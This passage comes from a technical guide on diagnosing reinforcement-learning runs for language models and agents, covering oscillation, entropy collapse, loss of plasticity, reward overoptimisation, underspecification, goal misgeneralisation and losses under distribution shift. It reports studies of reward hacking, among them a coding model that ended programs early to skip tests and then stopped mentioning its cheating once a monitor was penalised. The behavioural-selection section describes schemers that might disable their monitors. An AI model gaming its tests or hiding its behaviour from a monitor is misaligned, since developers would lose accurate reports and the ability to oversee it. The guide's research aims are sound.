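where $m$ is the inertia, $c$ the damping and $K$ the stiffness that pulls the reward towards its resting value. For the resting value itself they rely on Mroueh's fixed point, with the added assumption that there is only one.

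Most optimisers add a fraction $\mu$ of the last step to the next one, and this momentum supplies inertia. To save time, developers often collect attempts from a slightly outdated copy of the policy and replace that copy every $n$ updates. The corrections then arrive late and can push the reward past its resting value. With learning rate $\eta$, the damping is

$$c = \frac{(1-\mu)-K\eta n}{\eta},$$

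which turns negative when $K\eta n > 1-\mu$. Beyond that threshold, the model predicts that disturbances grow instead of dying out.

Ghosh and colleagues tested this threshold only in a toy problem, a softmax policy that chooses among eight answers with fixed rewards. They measured a stiffness of 0.12 in a separate stable run. With a learning rate of 0.3 and momentum of 0.8, the threshold is $0.2/(0.12\times 0.3)$, or about 5.6 updates between replacements. As they lengthened the interval, the smooth approach gave way to overshooting and then to repeated oscillation. For small learning rates and long intervals, the boundary was almost exactly where they had predicted. The reward kept oscillating but never diverged, because a softmax policy can't earn more than its best answer or less than its worst.

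They trained three real language models, with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, on a set of school maths problems, using groups of 4 or 16 attempts. The learning rate was so low that none of the runs came near the threshold. The predicted curve, with a slow start, rapid rise and plateau, explained at least 91% of the variance in training rewards. As the theory predicts, larger groups reduced the scatter between runs and left the average curve roughly unchanged.

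The slow start supports the theory less than it seems to. With a typical momentum of 0.9 and little delay, inertia should wear off within about ten updates, so a longer slow start probably has another cause, such as correct answers being rare early in training.

A developer who suspects oscillation should look at the raw reward, since heavy smoothing can make regular swings look like a flat line. Ghosh and colleagues also recommend watching the size of the gradient and the ratio between the probabilities under the current and outdated policies. In their language-model runs, both stayed within steady bounds.

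### When the attempts stop teaching anything

GRPO gets no learning signal from a group of attempts that all receive the same score. Suppose a model solves half of its problems 99% of the time and the other half 1% of the time, for an average success rate of 50%. With groups of eight attempts, about 92% of groups have identical scores, so the reward curve may look flat even though the model could still improve a lot on half the problems. With groups of 64, that share falls to about 53%.

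Ghosh and colleagues tracked this share during their runs. It started near zero and grew, most visibly in DeepSeek-LLM-7B-Chat, where a substantial share of the problems eventually gave no signal. Breaking down success rates by problem will show whether the model solves or fails most of these uninformative problems.

Training can also reduce the variety of a model's answers. Researchers measure this variety by entropy, $H=-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i$, usually averaged over the tokens (pieces of text) the model writes. Entropy is zero when the model is certain of every next token. In *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that entropy fell sharply early in training unless they intervened. They tested eleven models and three training algorithms. After 200 updates, a twelfth of the full run, entropy had fallen by 73% and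 the models had made 76% of their eventual gain.

They summarise the relation between entropy and test performance $R$ as

$$R = -a\,e^{H}+b,$$

with $a$ and $b$ fitted to each model. When entropy runs out, performance should stop at $b-a$. At low entropy the curve is almost a straight line, so each further gain costs about the same amount of variety. If a run starts with an entropy of 0.3, for instance, the formula predicts that losing 73% of it brings about 76% of the total gain.

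The reason for the decline is fairly simple. For a softmax policy, a small update changes entropy by

$$\Delta H \approx -\operatorname{Cov}\left(\ln p_i,\ \Delta\theta_i\right),$$

where $\Delta\theta_i$ is the change in an answer's logit and the covariance gives each answer a weight equal to its probability. Reinforcing an answer that is already common lowers entropy, and reinforcing a rare one usually raises it. Models mostly earn reward from answers they already favour, so entropy falls. It can rise again if a rare strategy takes over. When the coding agent of the earlier sections goes from exploiting the tests 5% of the time to 50%, the entropy of its choice between exploiting and faithful solving rises from 0.20 to 0.69. An unexpected rise in entropy late in training is therefore worth investigating.

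The predicted limit of $b-a$ applies to a particular way of training. Cui and colleagues added a penalty that restrained the updates most responsible for the loss of entropy. verl's *Recipe* (2025), which provides code for the method, reports that a 32-billion-parameter model then averaged 52.2% on seven sets of maths problems, compared with 45.8% under ordinary GRPO. A 7-billion-parameter model averaged 40.6%, compared with 38.6%, so both models could improve beyond the level they reached with ordinary GRPO.

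Later work has made entropy harder to use as a warning sign. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that how much entropy falls depends on the limit on each update's size, the reuse of old attempts and the diversity of the training problems. It also found that models that lose more entropy are worse at judging how likely they are to be right. *Quantile Advantage Estimation* (2025) notes that entropy can also explode, so that random variation obscures the training signal. A common remedy for falling entropy is to let each update raise a token's probability further, but the paper reports that performance can still stall later.

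Low entropy is sometimes appropriate, since a model that has found the only good answer should repeat it. Ghosh and colleagues suggest looking at when entropy falls. A fall after the reward has levelled off is fairly harmless, while an earlier fall may mean that the model has stopped exploring too soon. In Cui and colleagues' runs, though, most of the fall came while performance was still rising, so this warning would apply to many ordinary runs. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports a smaller example, a search agent whose entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps as it stopped exploring.

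A more direct test is to copy the model at the plateau and continue training the copy with more varied attempts. If the copy soon gets higher rewards, the original model hadn't converged on the best behaviour it could have learned.

### Decline on an unchanged task

Long training can damage a network's ability to learn, which researchers call loss of plasticity. In 2024, Shibhansh Dohare and colleagues trained networks on thousands of simple image-classification tasks, one after another. In one setting, accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about the level of a much simpler linear model. The later tasks were no harder, so the networks had become worse at learning.

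A reinforcement learning agent can run into this even if its task never changes, because its behaviour changes the data it learns from as it improves. Dohare's team trained a simulated four-legged robot to walk using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the method from which GRPO derives. In long runs on an unchanging task, the robot's performance rose at first and later collapsed.

One cause lies in the network's units. Many networks use units that output zero whenever their input is negative. If a unit's input becomes negative for all the data, it outputs only zero and receives no gradient, so it may never recover. Other units can come to duplicate one another. To detect the problem, a developer can train both a stalled agent's network and a new one on the data the agent is collecting. If the new network learns much faster, the old one has lost plasticity.

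Skander Moalla and colleagues studied collapse under PPO in *No Representation, No Trust* (2024). PPO is designed to limit how much an update can change the probability of an action. They found that over long runs, the network's internal descriptions of different situations became more alike. An update meant for one situation then changed the agent's behaviour in many others, despite PPO's limit. These descriptions deteriorated as performance collapsed, so tracking how varied they are can reveal a problem that the reward curve doesn't explain.

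These experiments used fairly small networks that learned from scratch over millions of steps. Language models are already trained when reinforcement learning begins, and they usually go through only thousands of updates. Khatri and colleagues' longest run had 7,400. It is unclear whether such runs last long enough for the same collapse to occur, but the risk should grow as developers extend them.

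### When the reward rises and quality falls

The reward is usually a proxy for what the developer wants. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured the consequences in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Human ratings are expensive, so they used a large model as the "gold" measure of quality and trained smaller proxy models to imitate its preferences. When they trained language models to score well on the proxies, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell.

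Let $D$ be the KL divergence between the trained policy and the original one, and let $d=\sqrt{D}$. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues fitted the gain in gold score as

$$R_{\text{gold}}(d) = d\,(\alpha-\beta\ln d),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy. (This $\beta$ is not the strength of a KL penalty.) Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$. The whole gain has disappeared by $d=e^{\alpha/\beta}$, about 2.7 times as far from the start. With illustrative values of $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.4$, the gold score peaks at $d\approx 4.5$ with a gain of 1.8 and returns to its starting level at $d\approx 12.2$.

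Larger proxy models and more preference data delayed the decline. A KL penalty did not improve the gold score at a given distance from the original policy, and its effect was similar to early stopping. The penalty can make training settle at a stable point past the peak in gold score, so a run can converge to a model that is worse than an earlier version.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Lorenz Wolf, Robert Kirk and Mirco Musolesi, 2025) studies what happens when developers repeatedly collect new preferences and retrain the proxy. The gap between proxy and true quality tended to shrink with each round, though later rounds brought smaller gains. Starting each round from the original model was reliable but limited how much the model could improve, while models that continued training from an overoptimised version often failed to recover.

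Scores from automatic graders can also diverge from true quality, as the trigger words of Egashira and colleagues showed. In 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported that a model being trained on coding tasks had learned to end programs early so that the tests never ran. A second model could often detect the cheating by reading the first model's written reasoning, but an independent check like this loses much of its value once training optimises against it. When the researchers made the second model's verdict part of the reward and optimised hard enough, the first model kept cheating and stopped mentioning it.

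Ghosh and colleagues compare training reward with reward on problems that the model hasn't trained on. With groups of four, reward on the new problems lagged behind training reward in two of their three models. They call this lag a sign of reward hacking, but it is at least as likely to be ordinary overfitting, because the same kind of grader marks both sets of problems. An exploit that works on every problem would raise both rewards together and go undetected. They also rescale each curve to its own plateau, which can hide a large difference between the final levels.

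### Telling the cases apart

If a run has settled at a stable rest point, checkpoints taken far apart in training should behave alike, and the model should return to the same behaviour after a small disturbance. The measurements below help rule out other explanations for a reward curve that looks settled.

| What is happening | What the reward curve may look like | Measurement that separates it from convergence |
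|---|---|---|
| Slow improvement | Flat apart from noise | Many repeated comparisons between widely separated checkpoints |
| Change that the reward doesn't measure | Flat | Differences in the checkpoints' answers and in abilities outside the training tasks |
| Groups with identical scores | Flat, below the maximum | Share of uninformative groups, success rate on each problem, and a trial with larger groups |
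| Loss of variety | Early rise, then flat | Entropy over time, and whether a copy with more exploration improves |
| Oscillation from outdated attempts | Swings that smoothing can hide | Unsmoothed reward, gradient size, and a trial with more frequent policy updates |
| Loss of plasticity | Flat or falling | Whether a new network learns faster from the same data |
| Collapse under PPO | Long rise or plateau, then a fall | Variety in the network's internal descriptions of different situations |
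| Overoptimisation of a proxy | Rising, or flat at a high level | Quality ratings that training never uses, compared across checkpoints |

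## Find what the training reward leaves undecided

Even when a run has settled at the highest reward available, the developer may not know how the agent will behave outside the situations included in training. A policy's training reward depends only on what it does in those situations, so two policies that act alike there earn the same reward, even if they would do opposite things elsewhere. Researchers call this underspecification. It limits the conclusions of all the earlier sections, because selection by reward can't favor one policy over another when both earn the same reward.

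### Why equal rewards leave the choice open

Barzdukas and colleagues describe a model as a mixture of complete policies:

$$\pi_w(y \mid x) = \sum_i w_i\,\pi_i(y \mid x).$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $y$ is a response, and $w_i$ is the probability that the model responds according to policy $i$. They call the components conditional policies because each one can behave differently on different types of prompt. Each component corresponds to a strategy in the earlier sections.

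Component $i$ has an average reward $r_i$ on the training prompts and an average score $d_i$ on the prompts it meets after deployment. Policy gradient changes the logit of $w_i$ at the rate $w_i(r_i-\bar{R})$. The deployed model's average score is $\sum_i w_i d_i$, but the training rule does not include $d_i$.

Suppose the coding agent, which can patch a program or rewrite it, always earns 1.0 with either method in training, where the programs are short. After deployment the programs are long, and patching works on 90% of them while rewriting works on 30%. An agent that always patches will then score 0.9, one that splits its attempts evenly will score 0.6, and one that always rewrites will score 0.3, although all three earned 1.0 in training. Which of these agents a run produces depends on its starting policy. While the agent still fails some of the time, the replicator equation preserves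 the ratio between the two methods, and softmax policy gradient widens any gap. Once the agent stops failing, neither rule changes the mixture.

In an underspecified problem, a policy that behaves well everywhere is among the top scorers, but nothing makes training pick it. Training that favours the wrong policy outright is a different problem. For example, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, mention a network for diagnosing skin cancer that relied heavily on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks carried real information about the diagnosis, so a network that ignored them would have scored worse on the training data.

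### Fifty runs that differ only in their random seed

D'Amour's team begins with a standard epidemic model, in which infected people pass on the disease at a rate $\beta$ and stay infectious for $D$ days on average. While nearly everyone is still susceptible, infections grow at the rate $\beta - 1/D$, so early case counts determine only that difference. A transmission rate of 0.3 with 10 infectious days gives growth of 0.2 a day, and so does a rate of 0.7 with 2 infectious days. Yet by the usual formula, infections peak at 30% of the population in the first case and about 5% in the second. In the team's simulations, the forecast depended on the fitting procedure's starting value of $D$.

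They then trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a common image classifier, changing only the random seed, the number a program uses to generate its random choices. On ordinary test images, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on ordinary images did not reliably predict its accuracy on damaged ones. A larger classifier trained on far more images reached 86.2% on the ordinary test, but its copies also differed much more on low-contrast images than on ordinary ones.

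Medical models showed the same pattern. Ten copies of a program that detects diabetic eye disease differed more from one another on photographs from an unfamiliar type of camera than on the standard test set. A comparison of two of the copies also measured how well their predicted probabilities of disease matched the actual frequencies. The two were nearly identical on the four familiar types of camera but clearly different on the unfamiliar one.

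These programs classify data and don't act in an environment, but the method is easy to apply to agents. A developer can train several agents with different seeds and compare their behavior in unfamiliar situations. If they behave differently, the reward has left something undecided. Matching behavior is weaker evidence that it hasn't, because every run may have learned the same strategy even though the reward allowed others.

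### The misplaced coin

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents to play CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player runs and jumps past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. The training levels were randomly generated, but the coin was always at the right-hand end, so an agent that headed for the coin earned the same reward as one that just headed right. When the researchers moved the coin to a random place, the agents still avoided obstacles skilfully but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The result was consistent across seeds.

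The share of coins collected can make this failure look milder than it is, because an agent heading for the end will often run into the coin by accident. In *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up study, a standard agent collected the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The standard agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at avoiding lava and monsters.

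Langosco's team also made the end wall permeable. The agent went through it in all 114 cases, which suggests that its goal was to move right rather than to reach the wall. These agents learned with PPO, which also trains a second network, the critic, to estimate how much reward will follow from each situation. The critic was trained on the same reward but learned a different substitute for the coin. Its estimates were highest beside the wall, and whether a coin was present made no discernible difference to them.

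A small change in the training levels was enough to break the tie. When the coin was in a random place in just 2% of them, the agents pursued it far more often in the test. If an agent that ignores the coin still hits it about 55% of the time, those levels cost it less than 1% of its average reward. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents learned to find coins anywhere in a level after training with coins spread over only the rightmost fifth. (Minimax-regret training, one of the remedies considered later, searches for informative levels automatically.)

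Other substitutes were harder to remove. Agents that had learned to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze kept using the corner as a guide until the cheese's position varied over quite a large region. In another game, agents earned reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. They trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. When later mazes had twice as many keys as chests, the agents went out of their way to collect every key, though half of the keys were useless.

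Langosco and colleagues count a failure as goal misgeneralisation only if the agent remains competent. To make this precise, they compare two explanations of a trajectory $\tau$, the record of what the agent did in the new environment:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)=\sum_R p(\tau\mid R)\,\eta(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)=\sum_d p(\tau\mid d)\,\eta(d).$$

The first explanation treats the agent as pursuing some reward function $R$, and the second treats it as following an arbitrary rule $d$. The weights $\eta$ express how plausible each explanation was before the agent was observed. If the agent earns little reward but the first explanation is more probable, it has competently pursued the wrong goal. In a small grid world, the calculation gave a probability above 99.9% that an agent walking to the goal's old position was pursuing a goal, and about 7% for an agent that got stuck. The team acknowledges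 that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

### The same shortcut in language models

Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026), in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, ran a similar experiment with language models. They used GRPO to train models on multiple-choice maths problems whose correct answer was always option A, then tested them with the answers in random positions. Qwen2.5-1.5B chose A 99% of the time and scored about 26%, close to chance. It scored about 67% when the answers were shuffled during training. Llama 3.1-8B scored 31%, compared with 82% without the biased training.

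Some models could still do the maths. A second language model judged that Qwen2.5-3B reached the correct answer in its reasoning but then chose a wrong option on 66% of the test problems. A simpler check, which looked for the correct number in the reasoning, gave 19%, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The habit of choosing A also spread to other subjects. On 50 general-knowledge questions, Qwen2.5-1.5B chose A 77% of the time after biased training and 27% after training with shuffled answers.

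Mishra and colleagues say that solving the problem and choosing A earn identical rewards, but this is true only of a model that solves every problem. A model that solves 67% earns an average reward of 0.67 by solving and 1.0 by choosing A, so selection favours the shortcut. The two rewards are nearly equal only for stronger models, which may partly explain why the larger Qwen2.5 models kept most of their accuracy. Mishra and colleagues warn, though, that size alone doesn't determine which models adopt the shortcut.

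### Generalisation failures built on purpose

In CoinRun, the researchers had to infer what the agents had learned. Barzdukas and colleagues avoided this by building the competing policies into the model. In the experiment described at the start, Alice answers questions under label A and refuses under label B, while Bob does the reverse.

To create the two personas, the team wrote four transcripts for each of 375 multiple-choice questions, one for every pairing of persona and label. After supervised training on the 1,500 transcripts, Gemma 3 1B began about half of its answers with each name. When the team supplied the opening "I am Alice", the rest of the answer followed Alice's rule. The team then trained the model with reinforcement learning on 480 questions under label A, rewarding correct answers whatever name the model gave.

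Alice's probability roughly doubled during this training, so accuracy under label A should have doubled too, but it rose only from 0.40 to 0.63. The team traced the discrepancy to measuring accuracy at temperature zero, where the model always produces its most probable output, which exaggerates the effect of a slight lead for one persona. In preliminary runs that sampled answers according to their probabilities, accuracy doubled from 0.30 to 0.60. The original model had scored 65.1% on the same kind of question, which suggests that reinforcement learning mainly changed which persona answered and taught the model little about the questions.

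Training under label B instead had the opposite effect. Bob took over, and accuracy under label A fell to zero.

Alice earns more reward than Bob under label A, but a policy that answers under both labels would earn exactly what Alice earns. Training under label A therefore could not favour that policy over Alice, and the team left it out of the mixture.

A larger version had six labels and twenty policies, one for each way of choosing three labels to answer and three to refuse. The team trained the model on labels A, D and F. The policy that answers under exactly those three took over because only it could earn the full reward. Accuracy rose to roughly 60% on those labels and fell to zero on the other three. If the team had trained on just A and D, four policies would have tied for the highest reward, and the reward would not have determined which third label the model kept answering.

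The last experiment used years as labels. Developers can try to keep a model up to date by regularly retraining it on recent tasks, and the team wanted to show how this could fail. They first trained a model on supervised transcripts from three policies. 80% came from a policy that answered questions up to 2024, 15% from one that answered questions up to 2025, and 5% from one that answered questions up to 2026. Each policy refused later questions. The team then applied reinforcement learning on questions from 2025, and then on questions from 2026.

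| Stage | Most common policy | Its share | Accuracy on 2027 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| After supervised training | Answers up to 2024 | 78% | 0 |
| After training on 2025 | Answers up to 2025 | 81% | 0 |
| After training on 2026 | Answers up to 2026 | 96% | 0 |

Each round of training fixed the problem for the year it trained on but not for the next year. The first round is a case of underspecification, because the policy that answers questions up to 2026 earns the same reward on 2025 questions as the policy that stops at 2025. But the policy that answers up to 2026 had a third as many transcripts as the other, and training on equal rewards preserves or widens such a gap.

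No policy in the mixture answered questions from 2027, so failure in that year was certain from the start. Including a policy that answers in every year might not have helped much, because it would have earned the same reward in the second round as the policy that stops at 2026. It would have gained on that policy only if it had started out more common.

The set-up is very artificial. An explicit label marks each type of task, a name in each answer identifies the policy behind it, and the researchers decided which policies the model would contain. They made some versions more natural, one change at a time. In one, the two kinds of task were reading comprehension and the original questions, which the model could tell apart without labels. In another, the language of the model's reasoning, English or Chinese, identified the policy instead of a name. The general pattern held, although in the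 second version the model occasionally switched back to the other language and answered correctly. Combining these changes proved difficult. We therefore can't infer from these experiments how often ordinary training produces such failures. The researchers think the mechanism may still be relevant because capable models can recognise some test settings without a label.

### Predicting which goal an agent will learn

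Brown and Young address the harder problem of predicting what an agent will pursue when nobody has built in the rival policies by hand. In their randomly generated mazes, an agent gained 1 for reaching its goal, such as a red cross, and lost 0.1 for each step that didn't reach it. Most agents then had a second stage of training, usually with a different object. The main analysis covered 108 agents, 12 with one stage of training and 96 with two.

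The researchers placed each agent in mazes that contained two objects and recorded which one it reached first. They tested 276 pairs, 100 times each, and included colours and shapes that no agent had met in training. To find out whether the choices were consistent, they gave each object a score for each agent, in the way that chess ratings work. The probability of choosing object $a$ over object $b$ is then

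$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_a-s_b)}},$$

where $s_a$ and $s_b$ are the scores. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the more popular object in 89.73% of the rest. Training had never rewarded consistent choices between objects, so this is a striking result. It means that an agent's behaviour in a new environment can be orderly even when the reward leaves it undecided.

Shape usually mattered more than colour. Langosco and colleagues had found the opposite in a different maze, where agents trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. A network may not always prefer the same kind of feature.

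Goals from the first stage also persisted after the second, even if the second stage didn't reward them. When the two goals shared a feature, the agent came to value that feature more and learned less about the new one.

Brown and Young explain these results with a method they call latent policy gradients. They replace the network's 4.8 million parameters with ten hidden variables $w$, as many as there are colours and shapes. An object with features $\phi$ has the score $\phi\cdot Sw$, where the matrix $S$ records how quickly the agent learns each feature and how far learning about one feature affects another. Training on a goal changes $w$ to approximately

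$$w + \frac{1/\tau-\phi\cdot Sw}{\lVert S^{\mathsf T}\phi\rVert^2}\,S^{\mathsf T}\phi,$$

where $\tau$ controls how strongly the agent ends up preferring its goal. In other words, training moves the goal's score to the target $1/\tau$ and shares the change among the goal's features.

Suppose that the target is 4, the agent learns all features equally fast, and all scores start at zero.

| Training | Value of red | Value of cross | Value of ring |
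|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Red cross, then red ring | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Red ring only | 2 | 0 | 2 |

When the second stage begins, red already gives the ring a score of 2, so only 2 more points are needed, and half of those go to red. The agent still values crosses at 2 because the second stage doesn't change that. It would choose a green cross about 2.7 times as often as a green ring, even though its most recent training rewarded rings.

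For the full test, the researchers trained 190 more agents in mazes that also contained distracting objects. A single set of 57 fitted numbers described all 298 agents. The method also predicted the choices of agents trained in two stages when it was fitted only to agents trained in one. It did worse when it left out everything before the last stage, but nearly as well when it left out the order of the stages, so order accounts for only a small part of the differences between agents.

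These results all come from one type of network, one training algorithm and one kind of maze. The method assumes that an agent's interest in an object is the sum of its interest in the object's features, which may not hold for more complicated goals. Each agent had only one random seed, so the experiment can't show how much two agents with the same training history would differ.

### Motives that fit training equally well

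Quite different motives could lead a capable system to behave the same way throughout training. Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris proposed the behavioural selection model in December 2025 to work out which motives training could produce. Barzdukas and colleagues describe their mixture of policies as a simple special case of that model.

In this causal model, a motive leads to actions, the actions earn reward, and the reward strengthens whatever produced them. This gives the motive more influence over the deployed system, and that influence has further consequences in the world. A motive is fit if the actions it produces in training cause it to have influence after deployment. *Fitness-Seekers*, a later essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes three families of motives that could all reach maximum fitness.

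| Family | What the system wants | Why it would exploit the coding tests |
|---|---|---|
| Fitness-seeker | Reward, or influence over the deployed system for its own sake | Passing the tests earns reward |
| Schemer | A later consequence of having influence, such as power to pursue a long-term goal | A high score helps it reach deployment |
| Kludge | A patchwork of narrower things, such as passing tests and pleasing users | Training has strengthened each of these habits |

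Training rewards behaviour, so it can't distinguish between these motives as long as they lead to the same actions. In deployment, though, a schemer might try to disable the systems that monitor it, while a kludge might have no useful habits for a situation far from its training.

Ties can also occur within a family. Language models often receive a single reward at the end of an episode, which is one complete attempt at a task. A system that seeks to maximize reward over the whole episode then behaves just like one that seeks to maximize the reward that follows each separate action. Their behavior can differ if training gives rewards at several points and counts later rewards for less. The second system may then choose an action that brings a small reward soon over one that brings a slightly larger reward much later, while the first chooses the larger reward.

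Redwood Research suggests telling some of these motives apart by putting the system in an isolated environment, giving it real control over its own training, and truthfully telling it that it has this control. A system that wants reward on the current episode should set its reward to the maximum. A schemer has a reason to refuse, since developers may decide not to deploy a model that misbehaves. But the system might not believe what it is told, and training it to pass such tests could just teach it to be more suspicious.

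One objection to the model is that it leaves out reflection. A system that thinks about its own motives could revise them in ways that would not be predictable from selection during training. One of the model's two authors accepts this and says that reflection might even be the main source of AI motives. That author still considers the model useful for the short to medium term, but expects motives to change during deployment as systems gain memory and communicate with each other.

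The model also can't predict which of the three families will emerge, because all three earn the maximum reward. Redwood Research accepts that other properties of the motives, which it calls implicit priors, must decide this. It argues that a single goal that applies everywhere may have an advantage over a patchwork of goals, since training strengthens it in more situations. It also argues that a schemer needs additional reasoning to check that seeking reward still serves its long-term goal. If the schemer never uses that reasoning during training, it may gradually lose it and become a fitness-seeker.

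These arguments are plausible, but they aren't measurements. The maze results give some reason to doubt the second argument, because Brown and Young's agents kept preferences from their first stage of training through 3 million further steps that didn't reward those preferences. Brown and Young also estimated a prior from data, the matrix $S$, but only for colours and shapes. Until someone can estimate a prior for motives, the behavioural selection model is more useful for listing motives to test for than for predicting which one a system will have.

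## Measure what is lost when the environment changes

Nobody can yet reliably predict which of several equally rewarded policies a training run will produce, so a developer has to test the trained agent in new environments. A single score from one new environment is hard to interpret, because that environment may be harder for any agent or may differ from the training environment in several ways at once.

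### Change one thing at a time

The developer should first specify the shift: new inputs, new dynamics, a changed link between cue and goal, or other agents that adapt. The developer should then build environments that differ from the training environments only in that respect, and keep them out of training. For example, to test the coding agent on an unfamiliar programming language, it is better to translate the existing tasks than to collect new ones from people who use that language, because those people may also want different kinds of programs.

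The agent then runs, without learning, in the new environments and in fresh episodes of the old ones. With $J$ for average return and $\pi$ for the policy, the loss is

$$L = J_{\text{old}}(\pi) - J_{\text{new}}(\pi).$$

To find out how much of the loss comes from a harder environment, the developer can also test the model as it was before reinforcement learning (the base) and an agent trained in the new environment (the specialist). The share of the possible gain that carries over is

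$$\frac{J_{\text{new}}(\pi)-J_{\text{new}}(\text{base})}{J_{\text{new}}(\text{specialist})-J_{\text{new}}(\text{base})}.$$

A value of 1 means the agent does as well as the specialist, and a negative value means training made the agent worse in the new environment.

The number of environments usually matters more than the number of episodes in each. If an agent's return varies between environments with a standard deviation of 20 points, a test on 20 environments has a standard error of about 4.5 points, however many episodes the developer runs in each. Detecting rare failures takes more environments, since an agent that fails in 1% of them still has about a 5% chance of passing in all of 300 chosen at random. If the developer uses the results to choose between checkpoints, the environments no longer count as held out.

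A low return also doesn't reveal whether the agent has lost a skill or kept it and pursued the wrong goal. Varying the two things separately helps. In CoinRun, the game in which agents learned to run right instead of fetching the coin, the design would look like this:

| | Coin at the right-hand end | Coin elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar layouts | Training conditions | A fall in score suggests a wrong goal |
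| New layouts | A fall in score suggests lost skill | Either or both |

The developer can also ask a language model explicitly for the intended behaviour. If the score recovers, the model still had the skill. If it doesn't, the request may have failed to bring the skill out, so a short training run in the new environment is a stronger check. A model that relearns the task much faster than the base model learns it probably kept most of the skill.

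### A bound for new inputs

In some cases theory limits the loss in advance. The best-known result comes from *A theory of learning from different domains* (2010), by Shai Ben-David and colleagues. It concerns programs that sort inputs into two classes. Let $\mathcal{H}$ be the set of all rules the learner could have produced, and let $\epsilon_S(h)$ and $\epsilon_T(h)$ be the error rates of a rule $h$ on the training inputs and the new ones. Then

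$$\epsilon_T(h) \le \epsilon_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}(S,T) + \lambda.$$

The middle term, $\tfrac{1}{2}d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}$, measures how much the two sets of inputs differ, as judged by the rules in $\mathcal{H}$. Any two rules disagree at some rate on the training inputs and at some rate on the new ones, and the term is the largest difference between these rates over all pairs of rules. The last term, $\lambda$, is the lowest sum of the two error rates that any single rule in $\mathcal{H}$ can achieve.

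The proof compares $h$ with $h^*$, the rule with that lowest total. On a new input, $h$ can be wrong only if $h^*$ is wrong or the two disagree. Their rate of disagreement on new inputs exceeds their rate on training inputs by at most $\tfrac{1}{2}d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}$, and on a training input they disagree only if one of them is wrong. Adding these terms gives the bound. If the training error is 2%, $\tfrac{1}{2}d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}$ is 10% and $\lambda$ is 3%, the error on new inputs can't exceed 15%.

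A developer can estimate the middle term from unlabelled inputs, but $\lambda$ depends on the correct answers in the new environment. It can be very large. For example, if the correct answer to every question flips, any rule that was right becomes wrong, and $\lambda$ is 1.

The bound also doesn't help with underspecification. Alice, the persona that answered under label A and refused under label B, matches an always-answering policy on every question under label A and on none under label B. If the learner could have produced both, the middle term is 1, and the bound allows an error rate of 100%. A large neural network can represent very many rules, so the bound is often this weak in practice. It is more useful as a list of conditions for guaranteeing a small loss: low error in training, no pair of possible rules that diverge on the new inputs, and some rule that works in both environments.

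### How small errors add up

An agent's mistakes also affect the situations it meets next. Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell studied this in 2010 for imitation learning, in which an agent learns to copy an expert from recordings. Suppose a task has $T$ steps, the loss at each step is at most 1, and the agent errs with probability $\epsilon$ in the situations that the expert visits. They proved that the agent's expected total loss exceeds the expert's by at most $T^2\epsilon$. For a 1% error rate and 100 steps, this bound is $100^2 \times 0.01 = 100$, which is also the largest total loss possible in 100 steps.

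The square appears because one mistake can take the agent into situations missing from the expert's recordings, where it may go wrong at every later step. In 2011 Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Bagnell proposed a remedy called DAgger (dataset aggregation). The agent first learns from the expert's recordings and then tries the task itself. The expert gives the right action for each situation the agent reached, the agent retrains on all the data so far, and the cycle repeats.

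The error rate $\epsilon$ now refers to situations the agent itself gets into. If the expert could recover from any single mistake at a cost of at most $u$, the added cost over $T$ steps grows roughly as $uT\epsilon$. With $u=1$, the 1% error rate adds a cost of about 1 over 100 steps.

| Steps | Bound of $T^2\epsilon$ | Expected cost if the first error ruins every later step | Expected cost if each error costs 1 |
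|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 100 | 37 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 10,000 (the maximum possible cost is 1,000) | 901 | 10 |

DAgger can't make a mistake recoverable. If an agent walks off a cliff, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the error bound is again quadratic in $T$.

Like DAgger, reinforcement learning trains an agent on the situations that its own actions produce, which gives it much the same advantage in the training environment. A shift in dynamics can remove that advantage. Suppose there is at most a 1% chance at each step that the new environment responds differently from the old one. The agent does as well as before until the first different response. If it can lose up to 1 point at every step from then on, its expected loss over 100 steps is at most about 37 points. An agent that met similar setbacks in training and learned to recover would probably lose much less.

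Tests on short tasks can make an agent look safer than it is. A developer who plans to use an agent for tasks of 1,000 steps should measure the loss at several task lengths and record what happens after the first mistake. If the loss grows much faster than the task length, the agent isn't recovering from its mistakes.

### What an agent must know to handle many shifts

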